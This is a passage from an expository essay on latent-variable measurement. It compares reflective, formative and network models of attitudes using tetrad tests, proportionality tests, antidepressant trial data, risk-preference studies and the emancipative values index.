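An attitude may also have several shared states. Dalege and colleagues estimated networks from a 1984 survey in which 2,257 Americans described Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Judgements of warmth, such as whether a candidate was fair or compassionate, were closely connected to each other, and so were judgements of competence. The networks were slightly more clustered than random ones with the same number of connections. If links are strong within clusters and weak between them, a voter can settle on the view that a candidate is kind but incompetent. Each cluster would then have a natural latent, but the attitude as a whole would not.

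### How strongly real attitudes are coupled

Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017), in *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions*, studied surveys of 16,988 people from American presidential elections between 1980 and 2012. They estimated 20 networks, one for each main candidate in each election, from ten beliefs and feelings about the candidate. The more closely connected the network, the better the ten answers together predicted the vote, with a correlation of −0.95 between the average distance across a network and the strength of the prediction. Within networks, the most central beliefs and feelings predicted the vote best, with a correlation of 0.70.

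These results show that redundancy varies a good deal between attitudes, but they do not show that mutual influence produces it. The connections in these networks were correlations between answers. In a reflective model, larger loadings would raise those correlations and make the answers better predictors of the vote. An answer with a high loading would also look central, because it would correlate strongly with the other answers.

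The network model does offer a distinctive explanation of why coupling varies. According to *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017), connections between beliefs and feelings strengthen when a person thinks about or encounters the subject, so people interested in politics should have more closely connected political attitudes. *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs* (2021) reports some support for this from a survey that followed people over time. Those who paid more attention to their beliefs during the study had less random beliefs by the model's estimate, and less randomness has the same effect as stronger coupling. The evidence was weaker for a second prediction, that people whose beliefs conflicted according to the model would report feeling the conflict.

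If this account is right, whether "how much Mara cares about the environment" names a natural latent depends partly on how much she has thought about the environment. A neighbour who rarely thinks about it might answer the same survey questions without having an overall attitude for Ben to recover.

### Redundancy from selection

Kruis and Maris show that selection can produce exactly the same distribution. Suppose ten opinions about the environment are independent in the population, and each is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. A television producer wants guests with clear views for a debate. She invites everyone whose ten opinions all point the same way, but only 7 per cent of people with a nine-to-one split and one in 1,800 of those who are evenly divided. If she follows the same formula for everyone in between, the guests' opinions have the same distribution as a ten-element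 network with a coupling of 1.5. If the ten opinions are then divided into two sets of five, both sets have the same majority view in 92 per cent of guests.

Here the opinions jointly determine whether someone receives an invitation, so the causal structure is formative. Kruis and Maris mention socioeconomic status as a score that could replace the invitation in this example. The redundancy exists only among the people selected, but a researcher with data only on them would still find it.

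### Temperature

The temperature of a simple gas is clearly a composite of its parts, since it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the gas's molecules. Wentworth and Lorell treat it as something we can calculate from the state of the gas, yet it is their standard example of a natural latent. A cubic millimetre of gas at room temperature and pressure contains about 25 million billion molecules, enough to determine the temperature of the whole container to within about two millionths of a degree.

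The molecules' average energy is redundant because they exchange energy when they collide. Suppose two boxes contain equal amounts of the same gas, one at 10 degrees and the other at 30. The average is 20 degrees, but we can't find it by measuring only one box. If we join the boxes with a metal plate and insulate them from the room, heat flows until both are at 20 degrees. The average and the formula for calculating it have not changed, but now we can find the average by measuring either box.

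According to Wentworth and Lorell, two sets of observations have an exact natural latent if and only if some quantity always has the same value whichever set we calculate it from, and the two sets are independent once we know that value. The condition does not depend on why the values match. For example, suppose someone removes one card from a pack, and we note the order of the rest before and after a thorough shuffle. We can work out the missing card from either order, and the two orders are otherwise unrelated. The missing card is therefore an exact natural latent, and it is the same both times because shuffling does not add or remove cards.

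Temperature also has reflective indicators. It causes the readings of the thermometers in a room, and those readings are independent of each other once we know the temperature. So the same variable can be a composite of one set of observations and a cause of another. Mara's concern could likewise be a composite of her beliefs and feelings, and a cause of her donations.

### Whether the shared state is itself a cause

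Mediation and redundancy are conditions on probabilities, not on causes. Wentworth and Lorell define a latent variable by its probability distribution given the observations, which leaves open whether it produced the observations or someone calculated it from them. Redundancy therefore does not require the reflective reading. A variable that differs between people can be redundant only if its indicators depend strongly on one another. That dependence can come from a common cause with enough good indicators, but also from consistency, mutual influence, selection or physical contact.

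A reflective theorist can reply that most of these cases contain a shared state that acts as a cause. If Mara's choices are consistent, it is most likely because she has a ranking in mind and consults it. In a large network, the average of all the elements affects each one, and no single element has much effect on the average. In a gas, the molecules surrounding any small region determine the average speed of the molecules inside it. Even Tony's three refusals, which had different mechanisms, all resulted from the same bad pizza.

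This reply has some force, particularly for mentalists such as Dietrich and List. They could accept the settled state of a network as a preference, because it could motivate someone's actions.

But "common cause" has a looser meaning in the reply than in the reflective model. Borsboom and colleagues hold that a reflective variable exists independently of its indicators. The state of a network consists of the beliefs and feelings that serve as its indicators, so it does not exist independently of them, and changing enough of them changes it. If any variable that makes the indicators independent of one another counts as their common cause, then every natural latent counts as a common cause by definition, and the claim no longer favours the reflective reading over the others.

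Sometimes indicators correlate because they share many small causes, without any single state that affects them all. *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (Revelle, 2024) describes Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, an old rival to Spearman's general factor of intelligence. Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small mental elements, and that scores on different tests correlate because the samples overlap. Suppose that Mara's concern is the sum of a thousand small, independent considerations, and that each indicator depends on a random half of them. Any two indicators then share about 250 considerations and correlate at about 0.5. Each correlates with the total at 0.71, just as it would if the total were a common cause with that loading. But the total is a composite of the considerations, and only the individual considerations affect what she does.

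The television debate is the hardest case for the reflective theorist. The guests formed their opinions independently before the producer chose them, so no shared state affects those opinions. Ana could still be confident that Ben can recover "is broadly in favour" from his description of the guests, but not from his description of the population they came from.

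## Tests that can tell the models apart

Redundant indicators can arise in several ways, so redundancy alone does not show that Mara's concern causes her donations and votes. The models also differ in other predictions, some of which researchers can test using correlations among the indicators, but the most informative tests need an experiment.

### Vanishing tetrads

A single common cause restricts the whole pattern of correlations among its indicators. Suppose four indicators have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The first two correlate at 0.56 and the last two at 0.30, and the product of these correlations is 0.168. The other two ways of splitting the indicators into pairs give 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42, which also equal 0.168. The products must match because each one multiplies the same four loadings.

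A tetrad is the difference between two of these products. If there is a single factor and the errors are independent, every tetrad is zero, or "vanishes". Suppose the first correlation is 0.20 instead of 0.56. One product falls to 0.06 while the other two stay at 0.168, so the tetrads no longer all vanish. No set of four loadings could produce these correlations, so they refute the model.

A composite implies no such equality. Bollen and Ting (2000) used this difference in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators* to test whether indicators cause a latent variable or result from it. They also worked out which tetrads vanish when a model includes both kinds of indicator or allows correlated errors.

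Passing the test is weak evidence for a common cause. If the indicators are uncorrelated, every product of their correlations is zero and the tetrads vanish trivially. Strongly correlated indicators can also pass without a common cause. In a network where every element influences every other equally, all the correlations are equal, so their products are too. The same holds for the television producer's guests.

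A failure can also have more than one explanation. Suppose concern is a common cause in Mara's town, but some residents think environmental groups and green politicians are corrupt, which affects both donations and votes. With Mara's loadings, each product should be 0.134. If the shared belief raises the correlation between donations and votes from 0.42 to 0.60, one product rises to 0.192. The test correctly rejects the model with independent errors, even though concern is still a common cause. The other two products remain equal, which suggests that the problem is in one pair of indicators and not in the whole model.

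In a sample, the products are never exactly equal, so researchers have to judge whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. The number of tetrads also grows quickly, from three with four indicators to 630 with ten. In *Bootstrapping a Test Statistic for Vanishing Tetrads*, Bollen and Ting (1998) found in simulations that the standard test statistic departs further from its theoretical distribution as samples get smaller and vanishing tetrads more numerous. The test is still useful because researchers have few ways to determine whether an indicator is a cause or an effect, as Bollen, Lennox and Dahly (2009) note in *Practical Application of the Vanishing Tetrad Test for Causal Indicator Measurement Models*, which applies the test to health-related quality of life.

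Partial correlations provide another check. A partial correlation is the correlation between two indicators after accounting for the others. With Mara's loadings, votes and survey answers correlate at 0.56, and accounting for donations and recycling reduces this to 0.42. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp, 2016) proves that in a single-factor model with normal distributions and independent errors, every partial correlation is closer to zero than the plain one, but never exactly zero. A partial correlation stronger than the plain one therefore counts against a single factor.

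A partial correlation of zero between two indicators, controlling for the others, would count against a reflective model with one latent variable, but zero is hard to distinguish from a small correlation when there are many indicators. If ten indicators each have a loading of 0.7, any two correlate at 0.49 and their partial correlation is 0.10. With 100 such indicators the partial correlation is 0.01, which only a very large sample could distinguish from zero.

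### Associations with outside variables

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) separates two claims about a set of indicators. The basic claim is that one latent variable explains all the correlations among them. The structural claim is that they are connected to the rest of the world only through that variable. The basic claim can be true even if the structural claim is false, but psychologists commonly establish the basic claim and then assume the structural one.

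The structural claim can be tested even though nobody observes the latent variable. Suppose that concern is 0.5 higher on average among residents of Mara's town who grew up beside the river than among other residents. If their upbringing is related to the four indicators only through concern, they should score higher by 0.30 on donations, 0.35 on votes, 0.20 on recycling and 0.40 on the survey. Dividing each difference by the indicator's loading gives 0.5. If the two groups recycled equally but differed as predicted on the other indicators, the result would be 0 for recycling and 0.5 for the rest, so a single difference in concern could not explain all four results.

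In general, for any outside variable Z and any two of its values, z and z*, the quantity

[E(xᵢ | Z = z) − E(xᵢ | Z = z*)] / λᵢ

must be the same for every indicator i. Here E(xᵢ | Z = z) is the average score on indicator i among people for whom Z equals z. The outside variable can be a treatment, an outcome or something that merely correlates with concern. Confounding does not invalidate the test. If wealthy families are more likely to live by the river and also care more about the environment, the structural claim implies that their wealth, too, is related to the indicators only through concern.

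VanderWeele and Vansteelandt give two versions of the test. In the first, researchers estimate the loadings from at least three indicators, assuming that the errors are independent. If they aren't, researchers may reject the structural claim by mistake. The second version avoids loadings by using an outside variable with at least three values, such as three neighbourhoods. Suppose the difference in average donations between the first and third neighbourhoods is twice the difference between the first and second. If the structural claim is true, the same must hold for votes, recycling and survey answers.

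### Life satisfaction and mortality

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied both versions to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, one of the most widely used measures of well-being. People rate five statements from 1 to 7: that their life is close to their ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with it, that they have got the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they could live it again. Earlier factor analyses had suggested that a single factor explains much of the variation in the answers.

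The data came from the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey. Kim and colleagues had already analysed 12,998 of its participants, adjusting for health, income, personality and many other factors. The most satisfied third were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as the least satisfied third. When the five statements were analysed separately, the figure was between 0.72 and 0.85 for four of them, but 0.98, or practically no association, for the statement about changing almost nothing.

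The first test used death within four years as the outside variable and included 12,135 people. The test statistic was 57.25. If the structural claim were true, the statistic would average about 4, and the chance of a value this large would be about one in 90 billion. For the second test, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt sorted 10,362 people into four groups by whether they died and whether they had exercised at least once a week before the survey. The statistic was 141.73, and it would average about 8 if the structural claim were true.

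Samples this large can reveal even modest departures from proportionality, so the separate results for each statement better show how much the departure matters. They suggest that satisfaction with one's present life and an absence of regret relate differently to mortality. The scale may still be useful as a summary, and it may be that none of the answers affects how long people live. Dropping the statement about regret might restore proportionality for mortality, but the remaining four could still relate unequally to other outcomes.

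Both tests also assume that an indicator rises by the same amount for each unit of the latent variable, which may not be true of real questions. In *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, VanderWeele simulated 1,000 people's answers to six questions that all depended on one variable. Answers to three of the questions varied with it almost only in the upper half of its range, and answers to the other three almost only in the lower half. A one-factor model fitted the answers extremely badly, while a two-factor model fitted well. Donations in Mara's town could mislead us similarly, because people indifferent to the environment and people hostile to environmentalism both give nothing.

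### Several causes behind one measure

In *Constructed measures and causal inference*, VanderWeele (2020) argues that the reflective and formative models both usually go wrong by reducing a complicated reality to one variable. One of his examples is social integration, which researchers often treat as formative. Chang and colleagues followed 76,362 participants in the Nurses' Health Study from 1992 to 2014 and added up their scores for attending religious services, taking part in community groups, having close friends and being married. The quarter of participants with the highest totals developed coronary heart disease at a rate 21 per cent lower than the quarter with the lowest.

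When Chang and colleagues examined the components separately, attending religious services more than once a week was associated with an 18 per cent lower rate of heart disease, while friends, groups and marriage had almost no association with it. A formative variable could match this result only by giving those three components weights close to zero, and few people would call the resulting variable social integration. In a related study, marriage was associated with lower mortality, so weights chosen for heart disease would not suit mortality.

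A formative variable's indicators must keep the same relative effects across outcomes. This requirement is the counterpart of the proportionality test for reflective models. Franke and colleagues found a violation in their film data, where the power of a film's stars increased DVD rentals but had no significant effect on VHS rentals. They also warn that the test is uninformative if the outcomes measure the same thing, because any set of predictors should then have roughly proportional effects on them.

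VanderWeele accepts the formative model's claim that researchers build their measures out of indicators, and the reflective model's claim that the indicators result from something that already exists. But he thinks that what exists is almost always multidimensional. Even a single indicator can reflect several things, since marriages differ in quality and religious services in content and style. In Mara's case, a donation might result from love of the river, guilt about flying and pressure from a friend.

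His examples are a reason to test each scale, but they do not show how often one variable is a good enough approximation. A single variable can usefully summarize even a complex system, as temperature does for the motion of molecules in a gas. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt accept that a single structural factor may be a reasonable approximation in some cases.

VanderWeele also explains how to interpret an association between a measure and an outcome when no single variable lies behind the measure. He treats the states that can produce the same score as versions of a treatment. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a high score for environmental concern mainly love nature, and 40 per cent mainly dislike waste. Among people with a low score, 10 per cent mainly love nature, 30 per cent mainly dislike waste and 60 per cent feel neither. If these states make people volunteer to clean the river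 at rates of 50, 20 and 10 per cent respectively, then 38 per cent of high scorers and 17 per cent of low scorers volunteer.

On VanderWeele's reading, the difference of 21 percentage points is the expected result of a hypothetical randomised trial. Each person in one arm receives a state drawn at random from those found among high scorers, and each person in the other receives one drawn at random from those found among low scorers. This interpretation holds only if the researcher has adjusted for everything that affects both people's states and their volunteering, and if the score does not help predict volunteering once the state is known.

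This reading applies to both reflective and formative measures, but it is less informative than an ordinary causal effect. In another town, 20 per cent of high scorers might love nature and 80 per cent dislike waste. If the low scorers were the same as before, the difference would be only 9 points, even though each state's effect hadn't changed. If researchers don't know what the underlying states are, they can't carry out the trial and will struggle to judge whether they have adjusted for the right variables. VanderWeele therefore recommends also examining the indicators one at a time.

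### Changing one indicator

Suppose Mara's employer offers to match donations to environmental groups, but for the first year makes the offer only to a randomly chosen half of the staff, including Mara. The offer raises these employees' donations by half a standard deviation on average. We count only what the employees give themselves, since the employer's share would raise the total even if nobody behaved differently.

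As with the recycling fine, the reflective model and a composite both predict that the other three indicators will stay the same, as long as the offer doesn't change anyone's concern. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between the two models.

This test can show whether donating changes people's attitudes or habits. For example, Mara might read the newsletters that arrive after her donation and begin to think of herself as an environmentalist. If donations are a causal indicator of environmental concern, or part of a network of attitudes and habits, some of the other indicators should rise too.

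The offer might also affect concern directly, for example by showing employees that their colleagues care about the environment. The reflective model would then predict changes in the other indicators in fixed proportions. If concern rose by 0.1, votes would rise by 0.07, recycling by 0.04 and survey answers by 0.08. In a network model, the changes would depend on how donations connect to the other indicators, so votes might rise while recycling stayed the same.

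Finding no change would be weak evidence unless the experiment was large. We would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations in survey answers. We would learn very little from Mara's own record, because if she voted for a greener party that year, the cause could be the match or something else, such as a flood.

### Changing the latent variable

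Intervening on the latent variable distinguishes the reflective model from a composite more clearly, because only the reflective model predicts that all the indicators will move in proportion to their loadings. Indicators that cause the latent variable should not move at all. For example, a drug that suppresses hunger doesn't change when someone last ate.

Antidepressant trials come close to this experiment, since the drugs are supposed to reduce depression and not just particular symptoms. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) combines 24 randomised trials that compared these drugs with placebos, and analyses ratings of 5,313 patients on the 17 items of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale after six weeks.

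The drugs helped on average, but their effect varied widely between items. They reduced the odds of a more severe rating by about 31 per cent for six core items, including depressed mood, guilt and anxiety, and by about 11 per cent for the other eleven, which include insomnia and weight loss. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the effect on a new, similar item could range from a large improvement to a moderate worsening.

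These results are evidence against equal effects, but the reflective model predicts effects proportional to the items' loadings. Gilbert and colleagues did not test proportionality because their model gives every item the same loading. Proportionality could still hold if the core items had loadings more than three times as large as the others. That is a big difference, although other researchers chose the core items because they seemed to measure a single dimension of severity.

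The drugs also have side effects, including insomnia, loss of appetite and sexual problems, and the scale has items for all of these. An intervention that affects some indicators directly can produce unequal changes even if the indicators have a common cause. Similarly, a chemical spill in Mara's town might make people care more about the river, but it could also close the recycling centre.

Romeijn and Williamson (2018) argue in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* that researchers who know what an intervention changes can also use it to choose between hypotheses that fit the existing data equally well. Suppose that half the people in a town care about the environment and half don't. On one hypothesis, 80 per cent of those who care donate and 80 per cent vote green, while among the others 20 per cent donate and 20 per cent vote green. On another, 95 per cent of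 those who care donate and 70 per cent vote green, while among the others 5 per cent donate and 30 per cent vote green.

Both hypotheses imply that half the town donates, half votes green and 34 per cent do both, so no survey of donations and votes could distinguish them. If a documentary made everyone care, the first hypothesis would predict that 80 per cent donate and 80 per cent vote green, while the second would predict that 95 per cent donate and 70 per cent vote green. This test works only if we already know that the documentary changes concern and affects donations and votes only through concern.

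### Common cause or network

A network and a latent variable model can imply exactly the same data, so good fit cannot show which of them produced the correlations. Researchers can learn more by comparing specific versions of each, such as a single factor and a network with only a few links. Partial correlations then help, because indicators without a direct link in such a network have a partial correlation of zero. But if the single factor fits better, a network with more links could fit just as well, and if the network fits better, the data might still come from two or more factors.

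Van Bork et al. raise a similar problem in research on general factors of intelligence, personality and mental illness. Researchers in these fields compare models that are nearly indistinguishable statistically but have radically different interpretations, so small chance differences between samples can lead to very different theories.

Data from a single occasion can also hide the influence of one attitude on another. Suppose Mara's love of nature is one unit higher than her dislike of waste, and that each year both attitudes move a quarter of the way towards each other. The gap halves every year and is about 0.06 after four years. If the same thing happened to everyone in her town, a survey taken then would suggest a single attitude. VanderWeele thinks this may explain why questions about anxiety and depression often appear to measure one factor, since there is considerable evidence that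 each condition can lead to the other.

Repeated measurement can help, but a simple analysis can mislead. Suppose concern is a common cause that never changes, and donations have no effect on votes. With Mara's loadings, last year's donations still have a partial correlation of 0.27 with this year's votes after we account for last year's votes, because last year's votes measure concern imperfectly and donations add information about it. A better analysis would estimate concern from several indicators each year and check whether people who donated more than expected for their level of concern later voted differently.

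An experiment with repeated measurements would be even more convincing. The employer could survey both groups of staff every few months to see whether the matching offer changed donations first and the other indicators later. The table shows what each model predicts, assuming the reflective model has one latent variable and independent errors.

| Test | Reflective variable | Composite | Causal indicators | Network |
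|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrads | All vanish | No prediction | No prediction | Vanish for some patterns of links |
| Partial correlations | Weaker than plain ones, but not zero | No prediction | No prediction | Zero between indicators with no direct link |
| Associations with outside variables | Proportional to loadings | No prediction | Indicators' effects keep the same proportions across outcomes | No fixed pattern |
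| Change one indicator | Others stay the same | Others stay the same, but the composite changes | The latent variable and its effects change | Connected indicators change |
| Change the latent variable | All indicators change in proportion to loadings | Depends on which components change | Indicators stay the same | Depends on which elements change first |

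## What the data show about risk preferences and social values

Few experiments change one indicator of a preference and follow the others, so researchers mostly have to judge from correlations whether the indicators behave like effects of one thing. Two large collections of data are especially useful for this. Psychologists and economists have measured willingness to take risks in dozens of ways in the same people, and the World Values Survey has asked about freedom and equality in about a hundred countries.

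### Thirty-nine measures of risk taking

Economists use risk preference to explain how people invest, what they insure and which jobs they take. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) reports 39 measures of it from 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36, who each spent a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin.

Twenty-two of the measures were of attitudes, in which people report how willing they are to take risks in general or in areas such as health, driving and money. Nine came from behavioural tasks, most of them with real money at stake. In one task, people pump up a balloon on a screen, earn a little with each pump and lose that balloon's earnings if it bursts. In others, they choose between lotteries. The remaining eight were frequency measures, which record how much people smoke, drink, gamble or do other risky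 things.

The measures agreed only weakly. After allowing for age, sex and city, the average correlation was 0.20 between attitude measures, 0.18 between frequency measures and 0.08 between tasks. Attitude measures and tasks correlated at 0.06 on average. When the researchers ranked the participants on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages looked almost as they would if the rankings had been random.

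Frey and colleagues then fitted a model with one general factor, which they call R, and seven narrower factors for areas such as health, recreation and work. Together, the eight factors explained 31 per cent of the variance in the measures. R accounted for 61 per cent of that, or about 19 per cent of the total. It explained much of the variance in several attitude and frequency measures, but little or none in the tasks. Similar models explain about 50 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests and up to 62 per cent in symptoms of mental illness. A stricter rule for including measures raised the variance explained in the risk model to 53 per cent, but only 13 measures met the rule, and none of them was a task.

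R was also stable. In a group of 109 participants who repeated all the measures six months later, the two sets of R scores correlated at 0.85. The average correlation was 0.68 for single attitude measures and 0.46 for single tasks. A total of unrelated measures would be no more stable than the measures themselves, so whatever the attitude and frequency measures share seems to last.

We can also compare halves of each group of measures, as we did for the ten indicators of environmental concern. If all attitude measures correlated with each other at 0.20, two sets of 11 would agree about 76 per cent of the time on whether someone takes more risks than average. If all tasks correlated with each other at 0.08, two sets of four would agree about 58 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

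### How many measures a researcher would need

Other studies also find weak agreement, though they differ on how weak. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni, Frey and colleagues, 2017) compared six paid tasks in the same participants and found rank correlations between tasks from 0.06 to 0.34. The article gives the median as 0.11, although the 15 correlations it lists have a median of 0.14.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 33 long-running surveys, covering 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. The average correlation across all pairs of measures was 0.17.

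The formula used earlier for environmental concern converts these correlations into the number of measures a researcher would need for a reliability of 0.9.

| Source | Measures | Average correlation | Measures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | Attitude | 0.20 | 36 |
| Frey and colleagues | Frequency | 0.18 | 41 |
| Frey and colleagues | Tasks | 0.08 | 104 |
| Bagaïni and colleagues | Attitude | 0.41 | 13 |
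| Bagaïni and colleagues | Frequency | 0.21 | 34 |
| Bagaïni and colleagues | Tasks | 0.20 | 36 |
| Bagaïni and colleagues | All together | 0.17 | 44 |

These numbers hold only if all the measures in a row reflect a single variable. The last row is misleading because measures of different types correlated at only about 0.1 or less in the meta-analysis. A researcher who combined 44 measures, most of them attitude questions, would mainly learn what the attitude questions have in common.

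More measures would not close the gap between attitudes and tasks either. Suppose people could answer an unlimited number of attitude questions and complete an unlimited number of tasks like those in the Basel and Berlin study. The correlation between their two total scores would be

0.06 / √(0.20 × 0.08) ≈ 0.47

so one total would explain only about 22 per cent of the variance in the other. The averages in the meta-analysis imply a correlation of about 0.35 or less. If Ana's idea of a risk-taker comes from questionnaires and Ben has only watched people bet, he cannot recover her variable however many bets he sees.

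### Noise or different preferences

Tasks might disagree because they are noisy measures of one preference, or because they measure different things. Two tasks that measured exactly the same preference, each with a reliability of 0.46, would correlate at only 0.46 because of noise. But the tasks in Basel and Berlin correlated at 0.08 on average, and correcting for noise raises that average only to about 0.17. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair's correlation separately and still found a clear gap between tasks and the other measures. They caution that the correction exaggerates some correlations when reliability is very low.

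In the meta-analysis, noise could explain more of the weak agreement between tasks. The tasks had an average reliability of only 0.25 and correlated with each other at 0.20, which is about 80 per cent of the highest correlation that such noisy measures could have. Attitude measures had a reliability of 0.61 and a correlation of 0.41, which is 67 per cent of their maximum. These calculations are rough because they use averages of widely varying values, but they suggest that many of the tasks would agree well if they were less noisy.

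Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main problem, because reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in correlations between measures. But if most tasks are noisy, noise can lower all of their correlations without explaining much about why some pairs correlate more strongly than others.

The choice of tasks probably explains why the two studies give such different results. Frey and colleagues deliberately sampled a wide range of tasks, including the balloon game and a test of reactions to traffic. The only factor that several of these tasks shared was one for choices between lotteries. Tasks in the long-running surveys mostly concern investment, gambling and insurance. Noise cannot explain why tasks and attitudes correlate so weakly, because correcting a correlation of 0.1 for the reliabilities in the meta-analysis raises it only to about 0.26.

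Pedroni and colleagues found that neither measurement error nor differences in numeracy accounted for the disagreement between their tasks. They also checked whether components of people's decisions, such as how heavily they weigh losses, were consistent across tasks. The typical participant gave a loss 1.36 and 1.64 times the weight of an equal gain in two tasks, but 0.43 times the weight in a card game. The researchers conclude that people probably construct their risk preferences in response to the task, as they seem to do in preference reversals.

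Some of Pedroni and colleagues' results are compatible with a shared risk preference. The card game classified 79 per cent of people as risk seekers and the balloon game classified none, but a reflective model allows indicators to have different averages, just as one exam can be harder than another. How the tasks rank people is more informative than these averages. Pedroni and colleagues point out that all the correlations between tasks were positive, which may be a sign of something general underlying the tasks.

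### Buying and selling the same lottery

*Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) deals with noise more directly in a survey of other economic preferences. It measured 21 kinds of behaviour, including generosity, punishment, overconfidence and attitudes to risk, in a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Many of these were measured twice with slightly different questions. Errors in the two versions should be unrelated, so the researchers could estimate what the correlations would be without noise.

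Even after this correction, measures of attitudes to ordinary lotteries fell into two groups. One group includes the lowest price at which someone would sell a lottery ticket, and the other includes the highest price she would pay for one. The two prices correlated at −0.11, although people who demand a lot for a ticket should also offer a lot for one if a single risk preference determines both prices. If we score every measure so that higher means more cautious, the correlations average about 0.53 and 0.38 within the groups, and about −0.12 across the 12 pairs with one measure from each group.

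Measures within each group agree fairly well, but a person's caution on one group of measures barely predicts their caution on the other, so noise is not the whole explanation. Chapman and colleagues suggest that people use the fixed option in a list of choices as a reference point. That option is the lottery in one group and a sum of money in the other. This explanation fits the division into groups, but the researchers also find that the data contradict other predictions of standard reference-point theories.

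Generosity looks much more like a single disposition. Altruism, trust and two measures of reciprocity had correlations between 0.34 and 0.86, but they fail the tetrad test for a single common cause, which requires all three ways of pairing the measures to give the same product of correlations. The two reciprocity measures correlate at 0.86, and altruism and trust at 0.60, which gives a product of 0.52. Each of the other two pairings gives 0.34 × 0.49, or 0.17. This difference is far too large to be chance in a sample of 1,000. The reciprocity measures must share something that altruism and trust do not, or vice versa. The reciprocity measures may share a method, since both are based on how much people return to a partner who has sent them money.

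Chapman and colleagues summarise all 21 behaviours with six components that explain 60 per cent of the variance. These components are composites, because the method calculates them as weighted sums of the behaviours. They are useful for describing the correlations between behaviours, but they don't show that six causes produce those correlations. When Chapman and colleagues allow eight components, generosity splits into two, one for reciprocity and one for altruism and trust, as the tetrads would lead us to expect.

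### What people's answers about risk have in common

Attitude measures agree with one another better than behavioural tasks do, but they are also all self-reports. Someone who thinks of herself as daring may say so on every questionnaire, however she actually behaves. Frey and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation. They suggest that people answer such questions by remembering similar episodes from their own lives, which would make the answers consistent and also tie them to real behaviour. They cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity, a related trait, in which people's self-descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks.

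Frequency measures, which record how often people take risks, are affected by more than risk preference. Bagaïni and colleagues note that people need the opportunity to take a risk, so someone without a car cannot drive dangerously, and that smoking and drinking may reflect addiction. On the mentalist view of choice, a researcher has to separate these constraints and other causes from preference.

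Later studies give the general factor mixed support. *Beyond money* (2022) analysed a questionnaire about several kinds of risk and found that adding a general factor raised a common index of fit from 0.56 to 0.87, a large improvement but still below the usual standards. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) separated attraction to risk from how often people take risks, and found that the general preference predicted behaviour poorly.

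Associations with outside variables are also a problem for a single-factor model. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* (2020) used the Basel and Berlin data and found that the links between brain activity and risk taking depended on the measure used. Differences in reliability could produce some of this variation. But if all the measures were related to the brain only through one risk preference, the associations should still be proportional to the measures' loadings on that factor.

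The studies support the idea that a lasting disposition underlies what people report about risk, along with narrower dispositions for health, money and recreation. This lasting disposition is a plausible common cause of the moderate redundancy among the attitude measures. Mutual influence could also contribute, for example if someone who takes up climbing comes to see herself as adventurous and then buys a motorbike. The laboratory tasks offer little evidence of a preference that determines every choice involving risk, since they show redundancy mainly within small groups of similar tasks.

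### An index of emancipative values

Researchers who study social values disagree about the model itself. Christian Welzel's index of emancipative values combines 12 questions from the World Values Survey in four domains:

- Autonomy: whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience.
- Equality: whether men have more right to scarce jobs, make better political leaders and need a university education more.
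- Choice: whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified.
- Voice: whether freedom of speech, and more say for people in government, at work and in their communities, should be national priorities.

Researchers average a person's scores in the four domains to get an overall score. They often compare countries' average scores and use them to explain, for example, differences in democracy.

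Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested whether a single reflective variable underlies the four domains. In data from more than 300,000 people in 99 countries, the model's fit was acceptable on one common index but fell short of the recommended value on another. Most of the questions about voice had loadings below 0.5. Sokolov concluded that the model was clearly wrong in some way, though not hopeless.

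### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

Comparing countries requires more than a reasonable fit in the combined data. The questions also have to be related to the latent variable in the same way in each country, a condition called measurement invariance. To state it precisely, we add an intercept τᵢ to the reflective equation:

xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

Researchers usually test three levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires the same questions to load on the same variables in every country. Metric invariance also requires the loadings to be equal. Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, where the intercept is the answer we expect from someone whose latent value is zero.

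Suppose people rate on a scale from 1 to 10 how far divorce can be justified. In one country the intercept is 4 and the loading is 2, so we expect someone with a latent value of 0.5 to answer 5. If the intercept in another country is 3, we expect a person with the same value to answer 4. The second country would seem less tolerant even if its people held the same values. If its loading were 1 instead of 2, the same difference in values between two people would produce half the difference in their answers.

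The index does badly on these tests. The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested it in four groups of countries, three Western and one in sub-Saharan Africa, and found that it was not comparable across them. They could not get a solution when they fitted the model to all 98 countries at once. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), the sociologist Maksim Rudnev recalls having the same difficulty in earlier work and blames it on the amount of non-invariance.

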